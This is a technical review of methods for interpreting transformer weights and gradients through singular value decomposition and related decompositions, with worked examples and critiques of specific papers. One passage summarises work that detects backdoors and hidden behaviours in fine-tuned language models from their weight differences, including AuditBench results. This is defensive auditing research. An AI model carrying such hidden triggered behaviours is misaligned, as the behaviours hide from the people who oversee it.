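The decomposition takes little compute, but interpreting the results can take a long time. Millidge and Black estimated that labelling 50 directions for every attention head in GPT-2 XL would take a person about 330 hours. The labels would still describe only what the network could do, not what it does on a particular input.

### Deleting one direction

To test whether a direction affects the output, Millidge and Black subtracted its term from the matrix:

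W_new = W − s u vᵀ

Here s is the term's strength, u is its output direction, and v is its input direction. The edit has rank one, like a ROME edit, but requires no optimisation.

Deleting the fire direction from head 22.3 of GPT-2 medium lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions from the same head. The prompt in this test strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the ice direction raised the word's log-probability. The experiment intervened on the model's parameters, and it supports the claim that the fire direction helps to produce that word.

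The edit was selective, but deleting a direction from one head or MLP layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to similar processing in many layers. They also chose a head near the end of the network, where a direction passes through few later layers before it affects the logits, so the result may not hold for earlier layers.

### Strength is not importance

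Ranking the terms by strength suggests that the first few matter most. But in the earlier example matrix W, with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), the stronger term produces nothing on the input (1, −1). If the network only ever sends W inputs along that direction, deleting each term has these effects:

| Matrix | Output for the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|
| W | (0, 2) |
| W without its stronger term | (0, 2) |
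| W without its weaker term | (0, 0) |

Deleting the stronger term changes nothing, although it accounts for 80 per cent of the sum of the squared entries of W. The amount a term writes depends on the input x as well as the strength:

average squared output of a term = s² × average of (v · x)²

If (v · x)² averages 0.01 for the stronger term and 4 for the weaker one, the average squared lengths of what they write are 0.08 and 8, which is 100 times as large for the weaker term. Even this calculation doesn't show whether later components use what a term writes.

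In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) ranked the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M from largest to smallest and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as all the query matrices, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Deleting the largest tenth always did substantial damage. For query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased as the deleted values got smaller, but for both MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle.

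Staats and colleagues base their explanation on the singular values of random matrices. If a large random matrix is square, its singular values range from about 0 to 2 on a suitable scale, so many are close to zero before training. If it is four times as wide as it is tall, as an MLP matrix often is, they range from about 0.5 to 1.5. Training can push a value below this range, so an unusually small value can be a sign of learning. In Pythia's MLP matrices, the input directions of both unusually small and unusually large singular values aligned with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. This comparison required running the model on text, and it shows a correlation without testing it by intervention.

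Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, while deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that these values become important only through fine-tuning. But only the model that lost them beforehand had a chance to compensate during fine-tuning. They also warn that removing small singular values could undo a model's alignment, but they did not measure alignment.

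These deletions removed a tenth of the directions from every layer at once. They show that weak terms matter collectively, but they don't connect any one of them to a particular behaviour.

### Directions that the matrix leaves open

When two singular values are equal, the matrix doesn't determine their individual directions. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane give a valid decomposition.

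When singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can also turn the singular directions a long way. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) has singular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has the same singular values, but its directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Changing each entry by only 0.01 turns the directions by 45 degrees. A researcher can still trust the plane that contains them, but a label for either direction alone would be unreliable.

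Millidge and Black doubted that this affected their results for OV matrices, because the singular values they plotted were reasonably far apart. One could check this directly by adding a little noise to the matrix and seeing whether the word lists stay largely the same.

Superposition creates a different problem. SVD gives only perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the matrix's rank (64 for an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium), so it can't separate a larger number of overlapping features. Suppose a matrix reads three features that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and writes each one back along its own direction:

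W = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ

The three terms add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix. SVD therefore finds only two directions, although the network has three features. Because the two singular values are equal, those directions could be any perpendicular pair. Reading both ends of each direction gives four lists of words but doesn't recover the three features. Some newer methods, including the one in Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters*, instead learn simple pieces of the parameters that needn't be perpendicular.

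### Query and key matrices

Millidge and Black had much less success in reading QK matrices as words. They suggest that these matrices handle the structure of a text more than its meaning. An induction head, for example, matches a token to an earlier copy of it, whatever the token is. A direction can help with this matching without resembling any group of words in the unembedding matrix, so it may have a function even if its list of words looks meaningless.

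Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined QK matrices without translating them into words. They split the attention score for two positions into one contribution from each singular term:

score = Σₖ sₖ (uₖ · q)(vₖ · k)

Here q is the residual stream at the position that attends, and k is the residual stream at the position it attends to. If W were a QK matrix, q were (0, 1) and k were (3, 1), the score would be 2, and all of it would come from the weaker term.

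Franco and colleagues first trained a small artificial model whose features they could observe directly. The model stored 20 features in ten dimensions, and its attention head learned to respond when one particular feature appeared at the attending position and another at the attended position. After training, the head's top singular directions matched those two features, which had also become perpendicular to all the others. When the model stored 100 features in 50 dimensions and the head used 20 pairs of features, all 20 pairs lined up with singular directions.

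They also proved that, for one pair of features, the match is exact when the model's features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when the features interfere only slightly. When a head needed more features than it had dimensions, some features shared directions, but most singular directions still matched a feature. Superposition therefore limits what SVD can recover from these heads, but SVD is still useful.

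No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether a head's singular directions match them. If they do, only a few terms should explain why the head attends to one token instead of others. They checked heads from the indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In the Pythia heads, one to four terms were typically enough by the end of training, although some heads needed more. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. When they randomly rotated the singular directions, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few terms.

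The count of one to four can understate how many terms matter, because Franco and colleagues looked for the smallest set of terms whose sum reached the total, and some terms are negative. If the contributions were 10, −6 and −1, the first term alone would exceed the total of 3, even though the second also matters. The random rotation is better evidence because it used a separate measure of concentration. Neither test deleted a direction. Franco and colleagues cite other work for evidence about causes, including *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), which builds circuits from singular directions.

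### Decomposing MLP layers in 2026

An MLP layer is harder to decompose than an attention head because a nonlinear function separates its two matrices. An input direction of the first matrix can affect many neurons, and their outputs may contribute to several output directions of the second. Translating the directions of both matrices into words therefore doesn't show which input leads to which output.

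*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) treats each singular term of an MLP matrix as a detector paired with an effector. The detector responds to a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the effector is written to the output. The paper also proposes a score for each term's direct causal contribution to the model's prediction. In the GPT-2 family, it reports finding the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate network to describe the model. One such method is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features.

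Xue and Andrzejak present faithfulness to the original weights as another advantage. The terms of an SVD add up exactly to the matrix, but this is also true of many other decompositions, so an exact sum doesn't show that the network's own mechanisms divide in the same way. If "direct" means the same as in path patching, the score also leaves out effects that pass through later components.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, argue that a single decomposition of a large matrix misses local structure. They instead divide the columns into tiles, usually 512 columns wide, and decompose each tile separately. They applied this to all seven types of weight matrix in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and used about 16,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to see what the matrices output in practice.

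Their main measure is each output direction's share of the squared length of the matrix's output, minus the share for a random direction. The table gives the average in percentage points.

| Layer | MLP output matrix, tiled | MLP output matrix, whole | Attention output matrix, tiled | Attention output matrix, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 19.2 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 20.2 | 9.0 |
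| 18 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 38.3 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.6 | 5.5 |

Tiling looks far better in most layers, but the measure favours it. At the default settings, the MLP output matrix has 18 tiles with two directions each. The 36 directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent, and their average can't exceed 2.8 per cent. Directions from different tiles may overlap, and their average can reach 12.2 per cent only if they overlap so heavily that the measure counts the same part of the output several times. At layer 12, the whole-matrix directions average 1.5 per cent, so together they cover more than half of the output.

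The choice of tiles is also arbitrary for an MLP layer. Each column of its output matrix belongs to one neuron, and the order of the neurons has no meaning. Shuffling them would put different neurons together in a tile, which could change the directions without changing the function the network computes.

Manvi and Tajreen carried out one kind of intervention, adding an output direction to the residual stream. They compared the resulting change in the logits with the word scores obtained by projecting that direction onto the vocabulary. In the last layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for MLP directions and 0.75 for attention directions. In the first six layers, it was between about −0.03 and 0.07 for MLP directions.

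Near the output, the word list that Millidge and Black's method gives for a direction is a good guide to the direction's effect, but in early MLP layers it reveals almost nothing about that effect. The low share of readable directions in early layers may therefore be due to the projection failing there rather than the directions lacking meaning.

The tiled method passed Manvi and Tajreen's tests for all 182 matrices, but the tests were lenient. A correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test. They applied that test only to the two types of matrix that write to the residual stream, and required a pass only from layer 6 onwards. Two other types failed with the raw weights and passed only after the researchers substituted matrices estimated partly from activations. Manvi and Tajreen do not claim that their directions correspond to concepts people would recognise.

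### Deleting concepts from CLIP

The most thorough deletion tests of labelled directions used an image model, CLIP. It is trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space, so researchers can compare a direction in its image network with any phrase. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) decomposed the OV matrices of all the attention heads in the last four layers of one CLIP model.

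One algorithm describes each output direction as a weighted combination of several concepts from a large list. It adds concepts one at a time, favouring those that are related to the concepts already chosen and explain a part of the direction that those concepts don't. Choosing only the nearest concepts might label a direction for red apples as "apple" and miss the colour. One direction combined "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", while another combined winter clothing with bare trees.

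To test these descriptions, they replaced the directions in the last layer with vectors rebuilt from the concepts. The model's accuracy on several image-classification tasks hardly changed, so the descriptions kept most of what those tasks needed from the layer, although they did not reproduce the directions perfectly.

They also tested whether the labels could guide edits. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background of a photograph can mislead a model about the type of bird. They used a language model to identify the directions related to backgrounds from the concept lists, then set the singular values of those directions to zero. "Worst group" in the table is the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst.

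| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Delete the same number of random singular values | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Delete whole heads chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Delete background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the labels identified parameters that contribute to the error. Deleting random directions did not have the same effect, though a control that also matched the strengths of the chosen directions would be more convincing. The improvement over deleting whole heads was much smaller than the improvement over no edit, so most of the benefit may come from finding the right heads.

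Other edits had smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues tried to stop CLIP retrieving unsafe images and captions by suppressing the relevant directions. Given unsafe text queries, the edited model retrieved the matching safe image 29.5 per cent of the time, up from 29.3 per cent before the edit, while a model trained for this purpose did so 46.3 per cent of the time. Strengthening directions relevant to a classification task and weakening others improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets.

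### Decomposing what fine-tuning changed

Researchers can also subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and decompose the difference. This removes what the two models share, so the terms with the largest singular values describe the largest changes from fine-tuning. When Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to classify flowers, the singular directions of the full matrices barely changed, but the top directions of the difference matched concepts such as "alpine flowers".

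*weight diff svd for llm monitoring* reports that the top singular directions of the difference between a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added. Its method detects the use of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) almost perfectly by checking whether activations line up with these directions. This is evidence that the directions are active when the behaviour occurs, but it doesn't test whether they cause it.

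*svd on weight differences for model auditing* changes the parameters themselves, by reducing each difference matrix to its strongest term. The researchers tested this on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. The method succeeded 85 to 98 per cent of the time when the behaviour came from training on synthetic documents, but only 18 to 38 per cent, close to the baseline, when it came from training on transcripts. They suspect that the geometry of the weight changes explains the gap. If fine-tuning spreads a behaviour over many terms, keeping only the strongest could discard much of it.

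## What does decomposing gradients show?

A gradient shows which small change to a model's weights would alter a loss or an output fastest, whereas comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning shows what training has already changed. A researcher can calculate a gradient for a single prompt without further training. Decomposing gradients can therefore link parameters to particular inputs, which the SVD of a weight matrix can't do.

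### One outer product per token

Suppose a layer computes z = Wx from the vector x at one token. Raising the entry of W in row a and column b by a tiny amount raises output a by that amount times input b, and leaves the other outputs alone. If δ lists the rate at which the loss changes with each output, then the loss changes at the rate δₐ times input b. Collecting these rates for every entry gives an outer product, a column multiplied by a row:

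∂L/∂W = δxᵀ

The vector δ is called the error signal. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients during training, finds it by working backwards from the loss. In the earlier example, the measure was the first output minus the second, so the error signal was (1, −1). Multiplying the input (3, 1) by each entry of the error signal gives the gradient's rows, (3, 1) and (−3, −1).

A transformer uses the same W at every token, so the contributions add up. For a prompt of n tokens:

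∂L/∂W = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

Each term has rank at most one, so the gradient has rank at most n. Its rank is lower than n when some of the inputs, or some of the error signals, are linear combinations of the others.

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) checked this on 100 CounterFact prompts in GPT-2 models and Llama 2-7B. In every MLP layer except the last, the gradient matrix's rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 per cent of the time. In the last layer the rank was one, because the loss covered only the prediction after the final token and no later attention layer could carry information to that position from the others.

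The result makes gradients much easier to inspect. Each MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium contains weights for 4,096 neurons, but the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" has only six tokens, so six pairs of vectors describe that matrix's whole gradient.

### Reading a gradient as words

Katz and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to turn these vectors into words, much as Millidge and Black had done with singular directions. This works only for vectors in the residual stream, which are the inputs for an MLP layer's first matrix and the error signals for its second.

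At the logits, the error signal for each token in the vocabulary is the probability the model gives that token, minus 1 if it is the target. Take the earlier three-word vocabulary, with unembedding rows (3, 1) for "fire", (−3, 1) for "ice" and (0, 2) for "the". If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the target is "fire", the error signal is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). Passing it back through the unembedding matrix gives a residual-stream vector:

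−0.8(3, 1) + 0.7(−3, 1) + 0.1(0, 2) = (−4.5, 0.1)

Projecting that vector onto the vocabulary gives "fire" a score of −13.4 and "ice" a score of 13.6. Training subtracts the gradient, so the update promotes the word with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues therefore read error signals from the bottom of the ranking.

GPT-2 medium completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona". In the gradient for changing this answer to "Paris", the layer 14 error signal at the last token had "Paris" at the bottom of its token ranking. The input to the layer's first matrix at that token projected to "team". In Llama 2, "Barcelona" often appeared at the top of the error signal's ranking, so the update would also suppress the original answer.

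They call this pattern "imprint and shift". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the current input, which changes how strongly each neuron will respond if the same input appears again. The update to the second matrix shifts the neurons' output towards the target word. Early layers were harder to interpret, as they are when other vectors are projected in this way. Most tokens had error signals close to zero, so a few outer products made up most of the gradient even when its rank equalled the length of the prompt.

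To test the idea, Katz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL without calculating a gradient. They took the input to the second matrix of one MLP layer at the last token, multiplied it by the target word's embedding, and added the result to the matrix. On 1,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer 99.4 per cent of the time, the same as with ROME. The edit carried over to reworded prompts 41.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for ROME. It also lowered accuracy on prompts about similar subjects from 11.2 to 6.0 per cent, while ROME lowered it only to 10.9.

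As with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that the test may not distinguish editing a model's knowledge from pushing its output towards a word.

### One matrix or many examples

"The SVD of the gradients" can mean a decomposition of either of two objects. One is the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix on one example. Its SVD gives input and output directions for that matrix, and the term with the largest singular value is the rank-one change to the matrix that would alter the loss fastest for its size.

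The terms of this SVD usually differ from the tokens' outer products, because singular directions must be perpendicular. Suppose two tokens have inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and error signals (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its input singular directions point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), and each term mixes the two tokens equally. Katz and colleagues avoided this mixing by examining the outer products directly.

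Some researchers use only the singular values. *MI-Distillation* (2026), which studies training a model on another model's reasoning, summarises each gradient matrix by two numbers. The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, measures the gradient's overall size. The effective rank measures how evenly that size is spread across the singular values. For singular values of 3 and 1, the nuclear norm is 4 and the effective rank is about 1.75. These numbers describe the strength and spread of a training signal, but they don't identify the parameters behind a behaviour.

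The other object is a matrix J with one row for each of many examples. Each row is that example's gradient with respect to all the network's parameters, written as one long vector. Each term in the SVD of J pairs a direction in parameter space with a pattern across the examples. The direction can include parameters from every layer, and the pattern shows how strongly each example's gradient points along it.

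J is usually too large to store, so some researchers work with K = JJᵀ, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the dot product of two examples' gradients. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the entry is 0.6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this dot product as measuring how similarly two examples respond to an infinitesimal change in the parameters. The eigenvectors of K are the same patterns across examples that the SVD of J gives.

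In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) compared these patterns with known features. One test used a small network that adds numbers modulo 29 by representing them as waves. The 56 strongest patterns almost entirely contained the waves for the first input number, with an overlap of 27.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random patterns. But this match existed before training, because it follows from the network's architecture and the structure of the data. The next 56 patterns matched the waves for the sum of the two numbers, and that match developed during training.

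Lin also examined Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. The gradient patterns identified 13 of 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word was a noun, better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations did. Lin points out that these results are correlational. The patterns show which examples have similar gradients, but Lin didn't change the model's parameters to test whether its behaviour would change.

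### Sparse pieces instead of singular directions

If the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are now gradients for two examples that use different skills, the SVD again returns the directions (2, 1) and (1, −2), neither of which corresponds to a single skill. Sparse decompositions allow pieces to overlap but require each example to use only a few of them. Here the two original gradients would be suitable pieces, since each example needs only one. A sparse decomposition can also have more pieces than dimensions, whereas an SVD cannot.

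*ELROND* (2026) decomposed gradients from diffusion models, which generate images, using principal component analysis (a close relative of SVD) and a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder was meant to give more interpretable directions.

An earlier and simpler approach was to cluster examples with similar gradients. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) used this approach to look for skills in language models. It assumed that predicting each token involves only one skill, but described this assumption as probably unrealistic. For instance, when a sentence has several plausible continuations, the model may use a different skill to predict each one.

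*Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) provides the best direct comparison. Matena and Raffel decomposed the same gradients from a 360-million-parameter language model in three ways, including a factorisation that lets each example combine several overlapping pieces, but only with positive weights. They then moved the model's parameters along each piece's direction and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The table shows how many times larger this divergence was on the piece's top examples than on random examples.

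| Decomposition | Sentiment | Topics | User requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |

All three methods found parameter directions that affected their own examples more than other examples. SVD was the least selective on three of the four tasks, even though Matena and Raffel ranked its examples in three ways and reported the most favourable result. They suggest that singular directions capture broad patterns of variation in the gradients instead of specific factors behind the predictions.

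Which gradients go into the matrix also matters. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) compared SVDs of gradients with SVDs of training updates, which also include effects such as momentum carried over from earlier steps. When a network learned several tasks at once, the updates gave directions no more informative than random ones, but decomposing each task's gradients separately still recovered directions linked to the network's features.

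### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, looked for directions in parameter space that matter to some inputs and hardly affect others. They call each direction a subnetwork. Their method, L3D, learns the subnetworks as follows:

1. Run the network on an input, and take its output on another randomly chosen input as a reference.
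2. Calculate the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the difference between the two outputs. The reference stays fixed.
3. Use a learned matrix to convert the gradient into one score for each subnetwork.
4. Keep the largest 10 per cent of the scores across a batch of inputs, and use a second learned matrix to rebuild the gradients from them.
5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients divided by the length of the originals.

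The columns of the second matrix are the subnetworks. Chrisman and colleagues limit the subnetworks' rank to save computation and because they expect a specialised circuit to handle fewer features than the whole network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than weights. Its subnetworks therefore don't have to add up to the original network.

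Chrisman and colleagues first used toy models in which they knew what the subnetworks should be:

| What the model computes | What L3D found | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces five features stored in two dimensions | One subnetwork per feature | 19% |
| Mixes ten inputs into ten outputs | One subnetwork per input | 6.4% |
| Mixes 30 inputs that occur in six groups | One subnetwork per group, and two unused | Not stated |
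| Squares each of five inputs | One subnetwork per input | 32% |

In the first model, L3D separated overlapping features that SVD would have mixed. In the second, Chrisman and colleagues could use the subnetworks to estimate the mixing coefficients accurately (R² = 0.92), even though the subnetworks shared parameters. They attribute much of the 32 per cent error in the last model to their settings, which kept 10 per cent of the scores for five subnetworks, an average of only half a subnetwork per input.

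Moving the toy models' parameters along a single subnetwork changed the output for the matching feature most. In the first model, this could switch off one feature's computation completely. Larger changes to the squaring model began to affect other outputs, although the matching output still changed much more.

The results on larger models are preliminary. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of an eight-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. One was most active when the model had to predict "a" after "Once upon". Another was active on "Thank", before "you". They judged that most of the subnetworks had a recognisable function, but they didn't use independent raters, and the reconstruction error was 40 per cent. The error was 23 per cent for one block of an image-recognition network, but many subnetworks were harder to interpret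 and 40 per cent were never active. Chrisman and colleagues reported interventions only on the toy models, so the evidence that L3D finds causally separate parts of a language model is still weak.

### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied a sparse decomposition to the documents used to fine-tune a model, looking for update directions that many documents share. This method doesn't require naming any behaviours in advance, whereas the usual way to connect training data with behaviour is to choose a behaviour and then score every document for its influence on it.

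The model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them. Rosser calculated each document's gradient for the 2.2 million added parameters, then corrected for curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends in different directions. Without this correction, the steepest directions dominate the decomposition. For example, if a gradient is (10, 1) and the curvature is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, dividing each entry by the square root of its curvature gives (1, 1), so both directions count equally.

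Rosser kept 6,800 of the corrected directions and decomposed the gradients into 500 pieces, called atoms. Each atom has a coherence score, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Only 43 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to kinds of task: short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Documents about the same topic did not form similar groups.

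Rosser then added five of the atoms to the model's parameters, or subtracted them, at five strengths, and counted how often each behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions. The table gives the most extreme results.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Blocks of code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Requests for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
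| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the most convincing result, because damaging the model would be unlikely to produce it. The decreases are harder to interpret. Rosser writes that all five behaviours fell to near zero, but blocks of code fell only to 28 per cent. The yes-or-no atom also made the model incoherent at high strengths, and Rosser didn't compare the atoms with random parameter changes of the same size. Coherence scores were an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, since the bulleted-list atom had one of the lowest scores.

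### When the gradient is zero

The main objection to using gradients for attribution is that they can miss parameters that produce the whole output. The earlier matrix W, with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), turns the input (1, −1) into (0, 2), and its second row produces all of that output. If the target is also (0, 2), the squared error is zero and so is the error signal. The gradient matrix for W is therefore zero, and the SVD of that gradient has no terms.

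The gradient is zero because there is no error to correct. A language model's loss gradient is rarely exactly zero, but it comes close when the model is confident and right. If the correct token has a probability of 0.99, the gradient at its logit is only −0.01. Loss gradients are therefore weakest on the examples the model has learned best. Rosser scaled the documents' gradients to equal length before looking for atoms, which helps with small gradients but can't recover a gradient of zero.

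A researcher can instead take the gradient of the output. In the example, the gradient of the second output, y₂, has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding up the results gives:

1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2

This is exactly y₂, and all of it comes from the second row. Each product estimates how much the output would fall if someone set that weight to zero. The estimates add up correctly here because y₂ is a linear function of W.

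Like the effects of separate paths in path patching, the contributions found by multiplying each weight by its gradient don't generally add up when weights from different layers multiply each other. If the output is w₁w₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, each weight contributes 6, for a total of 12, but the output is 6.

Even the gradient of an output can be zero for an important weight. Suppose the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − w), and w is 2. The output is 1, and small changes to w have no effect, so the gradient is zero. Setting w to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing a weight.

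L3D compares each output with the output for another, randomly chosen input. The two usually differ, so the loss is usually not zero. But the choice of reference affects which weights get credit. Suppose the output is (0, 2) and the reference is (8, 2), which is W's output for (3, 1). Only the first numbers differ, so the gradient of the squared difference is zero for the second row of W, even though that row produces the 2. If the reference is instead (2, 1), W's output for (1, 0), both rows have nonzero gradients. Chrisman and colleagues average over several references when they measure how much a subnetwork matters to an input.

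They also acknowledge that L3D depends on local gradients accurately predicting the effects of larger changes. They cite the success of attribution patching, which uses gradients with respect to activations, as evidence that this is often true. But Zhang and Wang found large errors in some attribution patching estimates, so the assumption needs checking for each behaviour.

Gradients of the loss are better suited to questions about learning. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes projecting them onto parameter subcomponents, learned pieces of the weights that people can interpret, to see what a model learns at each training step. In the Messi example, the gradient shows how the weights would have to change for the model to answer "Paris". To find out which weights make it answer "Barcelona", a researcher would at least need to compute the gradient of the "Barcelona" logit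 and then test the effect of changing those weights.

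## Can singular directions be tested by intervention?

Researchers can test singular directions by treating each singular term of a weight matrix as its own node, much as causal scrubbing allows, and then ablating or patching that node. This checks whether an interpretable direction affects a behaviour, since it may have no effect. It can also show which part of an attention head matters, which patching the whole head can't do.

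### One term as a node

If z is the attention-weighted mixture of residual-stream vectors that a head reads, the head writes W_OV z, and the contribution of term k is:

sₖ(vₖ · z)uₖ

After training, the strength sₖ and the directions vₖ and uₖ are fixed, and only the number vₖ · z changes with the prompt. A researcher can ablate the term by setting this number to zero or to its average, or patch the term by replacing the number with its value on another prompt. Millidge and Black deleted the fire direction's term from the matrix, which has the same effect as setting its number to zero on every prompt.

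The earlier matrix W, with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), maps the input (3, 1) to (8, 0) + (0, 2) and the input (1, 3) to (8, 0) + (0, −2). Patching the weaker term from the second input into the first replaces (0, 2) with (0, −2) and changes the output from (8, 2) to (8, −2). Patching the stronger term changes nothing because it is (8, 0) for both inputs, so the weaker term accounts for the whole difference in output between these two inputs.

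In an MLP layer, researchers decompose each of the two matrices separately. For the second matrix, z is the vector of neuron activations.

### How many terms does a task need?

*Beyond Components* uses this approach on every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. It gives each singular term a mask mₖ between 0 and 1, which blends the term's value on the clean prompt with its value on a corrupted one:

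mₖ(vₖ · z) + (1 − mₖ)(vₖ · z′)

Here z′ comes from the corrupted run. A mask of 1 keeps the term and a mask of 0 corrupts it completely. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise:

KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × sum of the masks

The first part preserves the model's behaviour, and the second pushes masks towards zero. QK matrices are an exception in that a mask of 0 deletes a term, because blending scores from two prompts inside one softmax would give misleading attention patterns.

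The researchers ran their tests on the indirect-object task, a task that involves completing a year with a later one, and a pronoun task with prompts like "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the table of results, exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and original models make the same top prediction.

| Task | Terms kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
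|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not reported | Not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The selected terms gave a much lower KL divergence than the strongest terms or random ones. But a divergence of 0.21 is not negligible, since changing two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each gave 0.37 in the earlier example. Exact match on years may be low partly because many years are correct.

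These results show that a small set of terms is roughly sufficient for each task. The other terms may still matter because the search, like ACDC, can drop one of two parts that do the same job.

### Several functions in one head

Heads in the known indirect-object circuit tended to have more terms with high masks than other heads. The researchers looked inside head 9.6, one of the name movers, by calculating how much each QK term contributes to the attention given to different words. They described three terms:

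- The strongest term picks out the first token of the text, whatever it is. Its mask was 0.53.
- The seventh separates names from actions, with average scores of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words like "went". Its mask was 0.64.
- The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. Its mask was 0.97.

In head 9.9, another name mover, one term scores the repeat of a name 2.31 points lower than its first mention. The S-inhibition heads have a similar effect, but Wang and colleagues had assigned head 9.9 a different role.

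The descriptions summarise attention scores, and changing one term at a time would test them better. Some of the descriptions are also weak. For example, a term in head 10.0 is described as favouring the indirect object, but it does so only 54 to 59 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from choosing between two names at random.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

The pronoun task provides a more direct test. *Beyond Components* identifies OV terms whose output directions favour masculine or feminine words, and compares how strongly the model activates them on each kind of prompt. Multiplying a term's strength by its average activation gives the amount it writes. The table compares the strongest term from each of two heads, and both terms favour words like "her" and "she".

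| Head | Strength | Amount written on "he" prompts | Amount written on "she" prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | 9.15 | −2.5 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 11.7 | 22.07 | 16.7 | 17.1 | About 0 |

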